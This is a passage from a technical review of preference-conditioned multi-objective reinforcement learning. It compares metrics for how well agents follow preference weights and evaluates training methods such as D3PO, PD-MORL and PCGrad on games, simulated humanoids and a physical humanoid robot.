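Selectivity does not distinguish the sluggish robot from the obedient one because it is a ratio. Each robot loses as much in energy saving as it gains in speed, so both score 1. Only Self-PRR clearly shows how weak the sluggish robot's response is.

### Conditioned agents against agents without weights

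De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual scores at least differ between agents that take weights and agents that don't. They trained three kinds of agent on each of three games: MOPPO with the weights as an input, MOPPO without that input, and ordinary PPO, which learns from a single reward. The last two can't respond to preferences.

Each game has three objectives. In Tetris, they are clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating pieces. In Snake, they are eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding death. The third game is a simplified battle arena (MOBA) in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Its objectives are avoiding death, gaining experience and destroying towers. The evaluators ran the conditioned agent at 30 equally spaced weight vectors and the other two agents for 30 batches of episodes. They rescaled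 the returns to a common range before calculating every measure except expected utility and Spearman's correlation.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Best-case expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | PPO | **1.330** | **0.4** | **2.307** | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO with weights | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | **0.848** |
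| Snake | PPO | **1.168** | 0.5 | **1.990** | **0.783** |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.310 | **0.4** | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO with weights | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | **0.783** |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.118 | **0.0** | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO with weights | **0.428** | 23.4 | **5.817** | **0.716** |

The only steerable agent, MOPPO with a weight input, had the highest hypervolume in Tetris but a lower one than PPO in the other two games. In the battle arena, PPO scored 1.33 and the steerable agent 0.37. Comparing the steerable agent with the other MOPPO agent is more informative, because the weight input is the only intended difference between them. In the battle arena, MOPPO's hypervolume was 0.365 with the weight input and 0.345 without it, so adding the ability to follow preferences hardly changed the score. In Snake and Tetris, the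 hypervolume was more than three times as high with the weight input.

Sparsity distinguished the conditioned agent from the others in every game, but the conditioned agent had the worst score. The agents without a weight input scored better because they return nearly the same result every time. Cosine similarity was highest for the conditioned agent in the battle arena and Tetris, by fairly small margins, and tied in Snake.

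PPO's lead in the battle arena partly reflects better play. The reference point was 0.1 below the worst rescaled return on each objective, so the highest possible hypervolume was about 1.1³ = 1.331. PPO reached 1.330, which means it came close to the best observed return on all three objectives at once. A player who wants any mixture of survival, experience and towers would get better results from the PPO agent than from the one that accepts preferences. Hypervolume captures this difference in performance, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can change how an agent plays.

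The rank correlations for the conditioned agent give a more detailed picture:

| Game | Objective | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines | 0.874 |
| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.959 |
| | Eating food | −0.160 |
| | Eating remains | −0.655 |
| Battle arena | Gaining experience | 0.737 |
| | Avoiding death | 0.520 |
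| | Destroying towers | 0.056 |

All the correlations except those for food and towers are statistically significant at the 0.001 level. A user can steer the Tetris agent on all three objectives. In Snake, a higher weight on avoiding death reliably leads to fewer deaths, but the agent tends to eat fewer remains when that objective has a higher weight. The average of the three Snake correlations, about 0.05, does not show this difference.

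The values below 1 are harder to interpret because the 30 vectors change all the weights at once instead of sweeping one. In such a test, the perfect agent choosing among policies A, B and C reached only about 0.66 for speed, so the 0.695 for rotating pieces may be close to the best that Tetris allows. An axis sweep would have helped to show whether it is.

The correlations also describe only selected agents. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 agents of each kind for each game, 270 in total, but evaluated only the best runs, chosen by success in the game and by return at equal weights. Nobody knows how much the correlations would vary from one training run to the next, because the significance tests cover variation among weight vectors, not among training runs. Selecting for a high return at equal weights could favour agents that follow the weights closely or agents that don't.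 Training took between about 3 and 17 minutes per run, so evaluating all 30 runs would probably have been feasible.

They also changed the weights in the middle of an episode, in the Tetris run where the agent began rotating pieces more often after a short delay. The run lasted about a minute, and they judged it by watching the behaviour and plotting the rewards. None of the measures above covers the delay, because all of them are taken with the weights fixed for whole episodes. For a robot that has to slow down when a child enters the corridor, the delay could matter more than the final speed.

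### Better fronts, weaker obedience

In the battle arena, the agent with by far the highest hypervolume received no weights. Jiang and colleagues found that even among agents that all receive weights, a higher hypervolume does not always mean that an agent follows its weights more closely. In their benchmark, GraphAllocBench (January 2026), an agent divides a city's limited resources, such as water and labour, among competing demands. At each step the agent can add or remove one unit of production for one demand.

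The three largest problems have 100 resources, 100 demands and five objectives. Jiang and colleagues trained three networks on them with the same preference-conditioned version of PPO. One was a plain network that takes the whole allocation as input in a list of numbers. The other two were graph networks, which use the links between demands and the resources they need. These two differed in how they summarised the graph. The results are averages over five training runs.

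| Problem | Network | Hypervolume (millions) | Ordering score | Equivalent Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Plain | 3.6 | **0.86** | 0.72 |
| | Graph, fixed summary | 9.3 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| | Graph, learned summary | **14.2** | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 6b | Plain | 4.2 | **0.87** | 0.74 |
| | Graph, fixed summary | 7.9 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| | Graph, learned summary | **14.6** | 0.70 | 0.40 |
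| 6c | Plain | 7.9 | **0.82** | 0.64 |
| | Graph, fixed summary | 25.2 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | Graph, learned summary | **33.7** | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The values in the last column come from reversing the formula for the ordering score, assuming that no sweep was completely flat. On Problem 6a, the graph network with a learned summary had about four times the plain network's hypervolume but a lower ordering score (0.67 against 0.86). On all three problems, the ranking by ordering score is the exact reverse of the ranking by hypervolume. On 6c, the network with the best front barely followed the order of its weights.

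This doesn't make the plain network the better choice for a city. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may move reliably between mediocre allocations. The ordering score also ignores the size of changes, so the plain network could have scored 0.86 with small ones, while a graph network with a much wider range of behaviour scored lower because of reversals that hardly mattered. Self-PRR would distinguish between these cases, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

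A third measure in the benchmark, the proportion of non-dominated solutions, is the share of tested preferences for which the agent's return isn't dominated by its return for another preference. On 6a the plain network scored 0.20, so for the other 80% of preferences, the owner could have done at least as well on every objective, and better on at least one, by entering different weights. The two graph networks scored lower, at 0.13 and 0.16. The measure can't replace a test of direction, because the inverted robot's five returns are all non-dominated and would score 1.

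The measures disagree in a similar way on the smaller problems when different training methods are compared. On Problem 5c, Pareto Set Learning reached 92% of the ideal hypervolume, slightly more than the 90% of Jiang and colleagues' agent. But its ordering score was 0.65 against 0.92, and its share of non-dominated solutions was 0.27 against 0.86. The two hypervolumes are too close to rank with five runs each, whereas the other gaps are large. On Problem 0, the simplest, Jiang and colleagues' agent had perfect scores on all three measures, so better fronts do not always come with worse controllability.

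### Variation between episodes

All these measures use average returns, or a single run from an agent that has no randomness, but an owner experiences individual episodes. The obedient robot's average speed return rises from 3 to 5 when the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose its speed return on single deliveries follows a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 4. A delivery at the higher weight will then be slower than one at the lower weight about 36% of the time, even though Spearman's correlation for the averages is still 1.

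Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found this problem in a language model trained to follow preference vectors. Its responses to the same weights varied a lot in reward, and the ranges of reward for different weights overlapped substantially. Their remedy uses a quantity that could also serve as a measure, the mutual information between the response $Y$ and the weights $W$ for a given prompt $X$:

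$$I(Y; W \mid X) = H(W \mid X) - H(W \mid Y, X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much reading the response reduces an observer's uncertainty about which weights the user entered. It is zero for an agent that ignores its weights and low for one whose responses to different weights overlap heavily. But the inverted robot would score as well as the obedient one, because an observer who knows about the reversal can infer the weights equally well from either.

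### Which measures to combine

The table compares the measures with the demands of direction, size, low leakage and proportion. Task performance needs its own measurement in every case.

| Measure | Direction | Size | Leakage | Proportion | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, best-case utility | No | No | No | No | Which weights led to which returns |
| Sparsity | No | No | No | No | Rewards agents that hardly change |
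| Paired expected utility | Partly | Partly | No | No | A capable agent can ignore its weights |
| Cosine similarity | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, if scales match | High scores for balanced, fixed behaviour |
| Spearman per objective | Yes | No | No | No | Can mark down a perfect agent |
| Ordering score | Yes | No | No | No | Averages over objectives |
| Rank accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | Counts plateaus as errors |
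| Self-PRR | Between the ends only | Yes | No | No | Everything between the ends |
| Cross-PRR | No | No | Net change only | No | Changes that reverse during the sweep |

Hypervolume is a poor test of whether an agent responds to its preference weights at all. Huang and colleagues reason that a humanoid that ignored its weights and scored about 0.5 on each of five objectives would have a hypervolume of about 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. All their policies had at least three times that hypervolume, so they conclude that all of them respond. But a policy that ignored its weights and scored 0.8 on every objective would have a hypervolume of 0.33, above the 0.316 of their highest-scoring policy on that robot. Their slope measurements are much better evidence that the policies respond.

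Axis sweeps can cover most of the demands at once. An evaluator can check the direction of each objective's response with the ordering score, reported separately for each objective rather than averaged. The difference between the lowest and highest returns gives the size of the response, in units the owner understands. The same runs also measure leakage, as the range of returns on every other objective, along with task performance and failure rate at each setting. Huang and colleagues come closest to this, with 75 weight vectors for five objectives. But their standard sweeps all keep the other four weights equal, so they could miss a fault that appears only when those weights are very unequal. Repeating the sweeps with randomly drawn weight ratios, like those Jiang and colleagues use, would reduce that risk.

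Paired expected utility is also worth reporting. It can be calculated on scattered weight vectors and compared with the score of an ordinary agent trained on one fixed reward. Without that comparison, an evaluator of the battle arena agents could report two good correlations and miss that an agent that takes no preference weights scored better on every preference. Evaluators who need returns to be proportional to the weights also need cosine similarity, calculated on returns rescaled so that zero and one mean the same thing for every objective.

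## Why agents ignore or misread their preference input, and training methods meant to prevent it

The battle arena agent received a weight for destroying towers throughout training, but changing that weight afterwards had almost no effect on the return it earned from towers. In Snake, the agent ate fewer remains when the weight on eating them was higher. Limits of the environment may partly explain these results, but training can also go wrong. Updates for different objectives can work against each other, one objective can dominate the others, and the network can learn a single compromise for every preference.

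### Objectives that pull in opposite directions

A gradient is the direction of change in a network's parameters that raises some quantity fastest. Suppose the delivery robot's network had only two parameters, with a gradient of (4, 1) for speed and (−1, 1) for energy saving. Adding the gradients gives an update of (3, 2). A small step in that direction changes speed in proportion to 3×4 + 2×1 = 14 and energy saving in proportion to 3×(−1) + 2×1 = −1, so the robot gets faster and uses more energy. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, as it is here (4×(−1) + 1×1 = −3).

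*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called D3PO and reports how often gradients for different objectives conflict. On simulated robots and other continuous control tasks, they conflicted in 36 to 53% of training steps (the paper gives 30 to 55% elsewhere). Conflicts were rarer early in training, when learning to stay upright helped every objective, and became common as the agent approached the Pareto front.

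The percentages alone don't show that the conflicts are severe, because two unrelated gradients have a negative dot product half the time.

The same researchers measured how much of the learning signal cancels when the algorithm adds up the weighted advantages. With equal weights and advantages of +1 and −0.9, the weighted advantages are 0.5 and −0.45, which add up to only 0.05, so about 95% of their total size cancels. In the experiments, the loss reached 60 to 65% per update, though another passage gives 50 to 65%. Chance accounts for some of this loss. If the advantages were independent and normally distributed, with equal spreads and equal weights, the expected loss for $D$ objectives would be $1 - 1/\sqrt{D}$, or 29% for two objectives, 42% for three and 67% for nine.

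Cancellation can be correct. An owner who weights speed and energy saving equally should be almost indifferent to an action that gains 1 on speed and loses 0.9 on energy saving, so the update should be tiny. Conflict between objectives under a single preference vector can make learning slow and noisy, but it doesn't explain why an agent would ignore its preference weights.

Conflict between preference vectors is a better explanation. The update from a delivery with preference weights of (0.8, 0.2) pushes the shared parameters towards acceleration, and the update from the next one, with (0.2, 0.8), pushes them back. These updates mostly cancel out while the network's output still depends little on the preference weights. *One Model, Many Goals*, a paper on language-model agents, gives this kind of interference as the reason that methods which sample one preference per update and combine objectives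 with a weighted sum often lose sensitivity to the preference.

### One average behaviour for every preference

An agent that ignores its weights has the same return vector $\mathbf{v}$ for all of them, so its average training score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}] \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

If training draws all preference vectors with equal probability, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}]$ is the vector of equal weights. The best agent that ignores its preference input therefore acts as if its owner always weighted the objectives equally. For the delivery robot, this means choosing Cruise, which earns about 91% of the best possible score. Learning to cruise brings a large improvement early in training, and the further gain from adapting to different preferences is small and easily lost in noise.

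Ambadkar and colleagues call this mode collapse, which they define as an agent having the same action probabilities in every state for different preference vectors within some region of the preference space. This definition is too broad because it also covers correct behaviour. For example, a perfect delivery robot sprints at every speed weight above two thirds, so it meets the definition.

One architectural remedy gives the preference vector a larger role by using it to generate the policy's parameters. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a second network, called a hypernetwork, and argues that a single policy network may not produce solutions suited to each preference.

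### One objective dominating the update

In the two-parameter example, the speed gradient is almost three times as long as the energy gradient, so their sum mostly follows the speed gradient. Unequal reward scales can cause this imbalance, and so can a fixed task reward that outweighs all the objectives in the preference vector.

An outcome dominated by one objective doesn't prove that training went wrong. He and colleagues ran ordinary PPO separately for each of nine weightings on a game in which a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. One objective dominated the resulting solutions, and they present this as a failure to follow the preferences. But the fisherman can't gather wood while fishing, so the Pareto front should be close to a straight line. A weighted sum selects one end of such a line unless there is a tie, so even a perfectly trained agent would spend all its time on one activity.

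### PD-MORL's cosine term

An early remedy for domination changes how the agent picks actions during training. *PD-MORL* (2022) learns a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$ that predicts each objective's return after action $a$. Methods of this kind repeatedly apply a Bellman operator, which sets the prediction to the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the best next action:

$$(\mathcal{T}\mathbf{Q})(s, a, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{r}(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w})\big]$$

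Normally $a^*$ is the action with the highest weighted sum. In *PD-MORL* it is the one that maximises the weighted sum times its cosine similarity to the weights:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\; \cos\big(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w})\big)\; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w})$$

An action that scores well only because one objective uses large numbers gets a low cosine similarity, so the agent usually doesn't choose it. The method also reuses stored experience for preferences that have too little of their own, and it divides the preference space among parallel processes so that each region gets its share of exploration. On simulated robots, its hypervolume was up to 25% larger than that of earlier methods, but hypervolume doesn't measure whether agents follow their preference input.

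The paper's convergence argument relies on a theorem that the operator is a contraction. If the weighted sums of two sets of predictions differ by at most some amount, they should differ by at most $\gamma$ times that amount after an update. The earlier example with weights of (0.9, 0.1) can be adapted to show that this is false. There, the cosine term selects (0.9, 1), with a weighted sum of 0.91, over (0.1, 10), with a weighted sum of 1.09. Replacing (0.1, 10) with (1.2, 0.1) leaves that weighted sum at 1.09, so the theorem implies that the result of the update shouldn't change either. But (1.2, 0.1) points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so the operator now selects the second action, and the discounted weighted sum in the update rises from 0.91$\gamma$ to 1.09$\gamma$. The method may still work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges.

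### Optimisation with a preference constraint

Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of control to weighted sums and conflicting gradients. Their framework, Preference Controllable RL, uses algorithms from multi-objective optimisation, which compute a gradient for each objective and look for an update that suits all of them. This takes a lot of computation because, as Ambadkar and colleagues point out, every policy update involves solving a small constrained optimisation problem over the gradients.

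Such an algorithm also needs a way to choose a point on the front. Once the delivery robot reaches Cruise, it can't go faster without using more energy. An algorithm that accepted only updates that improve every objective would stop there, even if the owner wanted Sprint. Yang and colleagues therefore add a preference regulariser, a term that ties the solution to the weights. They analyse its convergence and controllability theoretically, and report significantly better controllability than earlier methods in environments with up to six objectives.

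He and colleagues, a team that includes all four authors of that paper, spell out a version for language models. Their limit on how far the average rewards may stray from the preference vector $\mathbf{p}$ is a mean squared error (MSE) of $\phi$. The two goals are the weighted sum of the objectives and a penalty for breaking the limit:

$$\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}], \mathbf{p}) - \phi\big)$$

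The algorithm mixes the two gradients in proportions that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the gradients were (4, 1) and (−1, 1), the proportions would be 0.2 and 0.8, and the update would be (0, 1). A step in that direction improves both goals equally, whereas a step along the sum of the gradients would worsen the second goal.

This choice guarantees that the combined gradient either improves both goals or has zero length, in which case no small step can improve both. The guarantee does not ensure control, because in the second case training can stop with the rewards still far from the requested proportions. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large models, so He and colleagues minimise an upper bound that they can compute from the advantages.

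In the fishing game, a single policy trained this way achieved results on the Pareto front and close to the requested proportions, because it was trained for a different objective from ordinary PPO, which maximised a weighted sum.

### D3PO: clip first, weight later

D3PO keeps the weighted sum and changes the order of two steps. MOPPO adds up the weighted advantages and then clips the result. D3PO clips each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards:

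$$\sum_{i} w_i \min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the order affects the gradient only when the probability ratio $\rho$ is outside the clipping range and the objectives' advantages differ in sign.

Their example uses equal weights and advantages of +1 and −0.9, with $\rho$ above the upper limit. MOPPO's combined advantage is +0.05, so clipping removes the gradient. D3PO clips only the positive advantage, so the negative one still contributes −0.45 times the gradient of $\rho$, making the action less likely. They describe this as a valid signal that is lost when the advantages are weighted before clipping.

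But the action is slightly good for this owner, so it is odd to call a push against it a recovered signal. The same push would occur with advantages of +10 and −0.1. It brings $\rho$ back towards the clipping range, where D3PO and MOPPO favour exactly the same actions. Late weighting therefore holds the new policy closer to the old one when objectives disagree, which could easily make training more stable. It doesn't restore the 60 to 65% of the signal that cancels, because most of that cancellation also happens in D3PO whenever $\rho$ is within the range.

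The second part of D3PO targets collapse directly. For each preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, the algorithm creates a neighbour $\mathbf{w}'$ by adding a little random noise, and penalises

$$\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}' \rVert_1\Big)^2$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the action probabilities under the two vectors, and the second is the total change in the weights times a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, moving from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.45) should produce a divergence of 0.1. The penalty applies whether behaviour changes too little or too much.

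The next table gives results for simulated robots with two objectives each, averaged over five runs after 1.5 million training steps. Hypervolume (HV) is in hundreds of thousands, and paired expected utility (EU) is in hundreds.

| Variant | Humanoid HV | Humanoid EU | Hopper HV | Hopper EU | Ant HV | Ant EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full D3PO | 3.76 | 5.11 | 1.30 | 2.47 | 1.91 | 3.14 |
| Advantages standardised, then weighted, then clipped | 2.67 | 4.01 | 1.25 | 2.45 | 1.60 | 2.75 |
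| Advantages weighted, then clipped | 1.50 | 2.87 | 1.23 | 2.38 | 1.53 | 2.71 |
| No diversity penalty | 2.32 | 3.83 | 1.22 | 2.42 | 1.86 | 3.09 |

Both parts matter a lot on the humanoid, where the front collapsed to a single point without the diversity penalty, or with plain early weighting. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, all the hypervolumes are within about 6% of each other. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the diversity penalty raised hypervolume from 1.86 to 1.91, well within the variation between runs.

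The second row should isolate the effect of late clipping, but the paper describes that variant inconsistently. Its formula standardises the advantages before weighting them, while one of its proofs assumes that weighting comes first. Standardising last would undo much of the weighting, just as GRPO can cancel a small weight on a bonus, and would make the comparison unfair.

The size of the penalty has little effect. On the humanoid, multiplying it by anything from 0.01 to 1 gave a hypervolume between 3.72 and 3.76. The constant $\alpha$ has a larger effect. Setting it to 0, which penalises any difference in behaviour, gave a hypervolume of 2.50, and setting it to 10 gave 3.20.

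In longer runs of 5 million steps, D3PO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility on all six continuous control tasks. Yang and colleagues' method had an expected utility of 2.33 against D3PO's 2.48 on Hopper, 2.14 against 3.98 on Ant and 3.67 against 5.56 on the humanoid, and it didn't finish within five days on a nine-objective building-heating task. The gaps on Ant and the humanoid are large, but the comparison measured only front quality, so it doesn't test Yang and colleagues' claim to better controllability. Ambadkar and colleagues also take a sparsity of 0.00 on the humanoid as a sign that several rival methods had collapsed completely, but those scores have only two decimal places, and D3PO's own sparsity of 0.003 would round to the same number.

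They also tried weights that adapt during training to favour lagging objectives, and smooth-maximum combinations of the losses. Both made PPO unstable because the size of each update then depended on noisy estimates that clipping doesn't control.

### Where to combine the objectives

If late weighting is the cure, it should also help on other robots. Huang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training otherwise similar agents that combine their objectives at different stages:

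- **Reward level:** the algorithm adds up the weighted rewards at every step and trains one ordinary value network on the total.
- **Advantage level:** the algorithm adds up the objectives' separate advantages before clipping, as in MOPPO.
- **Loss level:** the algorithm clips each objective separately before adding, as in D3PO, but without the diversity penalty.
- **Gradient surgery (PCGrad):** the algorithm computes a gradient for each objective's clipped loss and removes the part that points against another objective's gradient.

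On the gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1), PCGrad produces (2.5, 2.5) and about (−0.3, 1.2). Their sum, about (2.2, 3.7), improves both objectives.

In theory, the first three should often behave alike. An advantage estimate is a weighted sum of rewards and value predictions, so combining the rewards first gives the same result as combining the advantages later, provided the value predictions add up in the same way. The loss-level agent differs from the advantage-level agent only when clipping takes effect and the objectives disagree. Large differences between the three must therefore come mainly from how well the value networks learn, clipping, or details such as rescaling.

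The researchers used two independently written humanoid simulators, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, and trained each agent three times for 1.2 billion steps. In MimicKit, the walking direction was fixed in one task and kept changing in the other.

| Simulator | Combination | Hypervolume | Self-PRR | Cross-PRR | Selectivity | Rank accuracy | Task reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.847 | 0.761 | 7.4% |
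| | Advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.811 | 0.409 | 8.0% |
| | Loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.792 | 0.414 | 7.9% |
| | PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.800 | 0.393 | 8.4% |
| MimicKit, fixed direction | Reward | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.924 | 0.870 | 0.34% |
| | Advantage | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.25% |
| | Loss | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.937 | 0.858 | 0.32% |
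| MimicKit, changing direction | Reward | 0.178 | 0.479 | 0.365 | 1.32 | 0.966 | 0.813 | 0.26% |
| | Advantage | 0.199 | 0.480 | 0.319 | 1.50 | 0.971 | 0.809 | 0.22% |
| | Loss | 0.201 | 0.471 | 0.315 | 1.50 | 0.975 | 0.807 | 0.17% |

In ProtoMotions, the agent that combined the rewards early had about twice the response to a change in preference weight and three times the hypervolume, but the other three agents had higher selectivity. Huang and colleagues suggest a tradeoff between range and precision. Keeping the objectives separate for longer would stop one from affecting another but would weaken the response.

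The task reward points to a less flattering explanation. The three later methods scored about 0.4 for following the target heading and speed, against 0.76 for the reward-level agent. They had learned the basic task badly, and a robot that changes little in response to anything also leaks little. Results for the separate style objectives support this:

| Style objective | Reward level: Self-PRR | Reward level: Cross-PRR | Advantage level: Self-PRR | Advantage level: Cross-PRR |
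|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving | 0.295 | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Arm swing | 0.703 | 0.152 | 0.240 | 0.038 |
| Foot clearance | 0.790 | 0.290 | 0.575 | 0.331 |
| Step width | 0.315 | 0.167 | 0.297 | 0.076 |
| Smoothness | 0.165 | 0.375 | 0.009 | 0.037 |

The advantage-level agent has a better ratio of intended to unintended change than the reward-level agent only for arm swing and step width. The ratios are the same for energy saving, about 0.67, and the reward-level agent does better for foot clearance and smoothness. The advantage-level agent practically ignores the weight on smoothness, with a rank accuracy of 0.53 compared with 0.5 for chance. Its higher overall selectivity doesn't reflect this, because an objective that barely responds adds almost nothing to the average intended or unintended change.

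For both agents, changing the weight on energy saving or smoothness affects the other styles more than the one it is meant to control. No combination method is likely to fix this completely, because a humanoid that uses less power will probably also swing its arms less and lift its feet less.

In MimicKit, where all the agents learned the task well, the methods with later combination had larger hypervolumes, and the response was about the same for all methods. Later combination still reduced leakage modestly, from 0.40 to 0.35 with a fixed direction and from 0.37 to 0.32 with a changing one. This reduction was the most consistent result in the study.

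Every method performed badly in a smaller test in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The preference vector covered nine objectives, including progress, speed and lane keeping.

| Combination | Paired expected utility | Self-PRR | Cross-PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.608 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 |
| Advantage | 0.634 | 0.0263 | 0.0246 |
| Loss | 0.586 | 0.0015 | 0.0112 |

If MetaDrive's scores use the same 0-to-1 scale, raising a weight from 0 to 1 would change the corresponding objective by less than 3% of the range in the best case and about 0.15% in the worst. A user would call all three cars unresponsive, but their expected utility doesn't show this. Huang and colleagues see a pattern broadly similar to that of the humanoids, but in MetaDrive the advantage-level agent had the most leakage, and the loss-level agent's low leakage was still seven times its intended response. The variation they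 report comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show whether new training runs would give the same ranking.

A likely cause is that the simulator's own driving reward dominated the preference-weighted objectives. It kept a fixed weight of 1, while the nine preference weights sum to 1 and so average only 0.11 each. Several of the objectives also overlap, which limits how well any agent could trade one off against another. For example, a car that makes faster progress tends to complete more of its route.

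### Late weighting on trial

Comparing the loss-level and advantage-level agents, which differ in when they clip, is the fairest test of D3PO's central claim. Their hypervolumes were 0.103 and 0.109 in ProtoMotions, 0.290 and 0.298 in MimicKit with a fixed direction, and 0.201 and 0.199 in MimicKit with a changing direction. All three differences are within the variation between runs. On Ambadkar and colleagues' humanoid, the equivalent change raised hypervolume from 2.67 to 3.76.

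Both results could be right. Huang and colleagues trained for 800 times as long as the D3PO ablations, so late clipping may mainly speed up early learning. The D3PO variants in that comparison also included the diversity penalty, which clipping doesn't restrain. The penalty may push $\rho$ out of the clipping range more often, which would give late clipping more to correct. Neither explanation supports the broader claim that early weighting is the main reason preference-conditioned agents fail. The reward-level agent, which combined its objectives earliest, was the easiest to steer in ProtoMotions.

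*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) still combines objectives early, by applying the weights to the reward. Like GRPO, it replaces the value network with comparisons within a group of runs. Every run in a group receives the same preference vector, because scores under different weights would not be comparable. Some groups get exactly equal weights, which make the reward match the fixed formula an ordinary agent would use.

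### Whether different behaviour means control

D3PO's diversity penalty requires behaviour to change when the weights change, but not in any particular way. A delivery robot that reversed its responses, crawling when its owner asked for speed, would receive the same penalty as an obedient one, because reversing the preference vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged. A robot could also satisfy the penalty by driving on the left of the corridor for some weights and on the right for others, even if this had no effect on speed or energy. The penalty also discourages some correct behaviour, such as sprinting at speed weights of both 0.7 and 0.9, because the behaviour changes too little. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the reward to override the penalty where only a few behaviours are worth having, which is plausible given how small they make the penalty.

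The weighted advantages have to determine the direction in which behaviour changes with the preferences. The penalty can help by keeping the network sensitive to its preference input, so that updates for different weights don't all produce the same behaviour. The humanoid results fit this account, since adding the penalty raised paired expected utility from 3.83 to 5.11. That increase would be hard to achieve if the new differences in behaviour mostly went the wrong way, although better running at every preference setting could also have raised the score.

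The constraint in He et al. is more specific because it ties the rewards themselves to the weights. A model that reversed its preferences would violate this constraint.

An axis sweep on D3PO with and without its diversity penalty would show how much of the difference added by the penalty is control. Ambadkar and colleagues demonstrate users moving sliders while a simulated robot runs, but they report neither Self-PRR nor rank accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested late clipping without the diversity penalty.

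## Steering agents after training: robots, changed conditions and language models

Most measurements so far come from the simulator or game in which the agent trained. Someone who buys a delivery robot will run it on real floors in unfamiliar buildings, choosing the weights on the spot and sometimes changing them during a delivery. There are good measurements for new weights in a familiar simulator, but very few for physical robots.

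### New weights on a familiar task

*PCHC* gives the clearest figures. It uses one policy to get a Unitree G1 humanoid robot up from lying face down, and two weights set how much the policy favors saving energy over resisting pushes. The evaluation ran 1,000 simulated robots at each of five weightings and measured falls and energy use in joules instead of rewards.

| Weight on saving energy | Weight on resisting pushes | Average energy (J) | Still standing after strong pushes |
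|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 666 | 97% |
| Fixed reward | | 550 | 69% |

As the weight in a second policy, for walking, moved from stability to stride length, the average stride grew from 0.42 to 0.79 metres and the deviation from the intended path from 0.23 to 0.85 metres. In both tasks, every change in the weights moved the results in the right direction. With two objectives, any change of weights is an axis sweep, so a perfect agent would show the same pattern. At equal weights, the adjustable policy also did better than the fixed-reward policy on both energy and balance.

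The totals don't show that the weighting mainly affects the energy the robot uses after it has stood up. Between the two extreme weightings, the energy figure for getting up rose by only 6%, from 743 to 790, while the figure for standing afterwards rose by 55%, from 417 to 647. An owner can therefore do little to make the robot get up with less effort by changing the weighting.

The policy has five expert subnetworks at positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a line, and the weights set the shape of a curve over that line (a Beta distribution). The height of the curve at each position determines that expert's share of the output, so nearby weights should produce similar blends. As written, the formula would leave the two outer experts with no influence, because a Beta curve with both parameters above 1 has zero height at 0 and 1. The code presumably handles these experts in some other way.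 Replacing the curve with an ordinary learned gate lowered the hypervolume slightly for getting up, from 314 to 306, and from 0.20 to 0.14 for walking.

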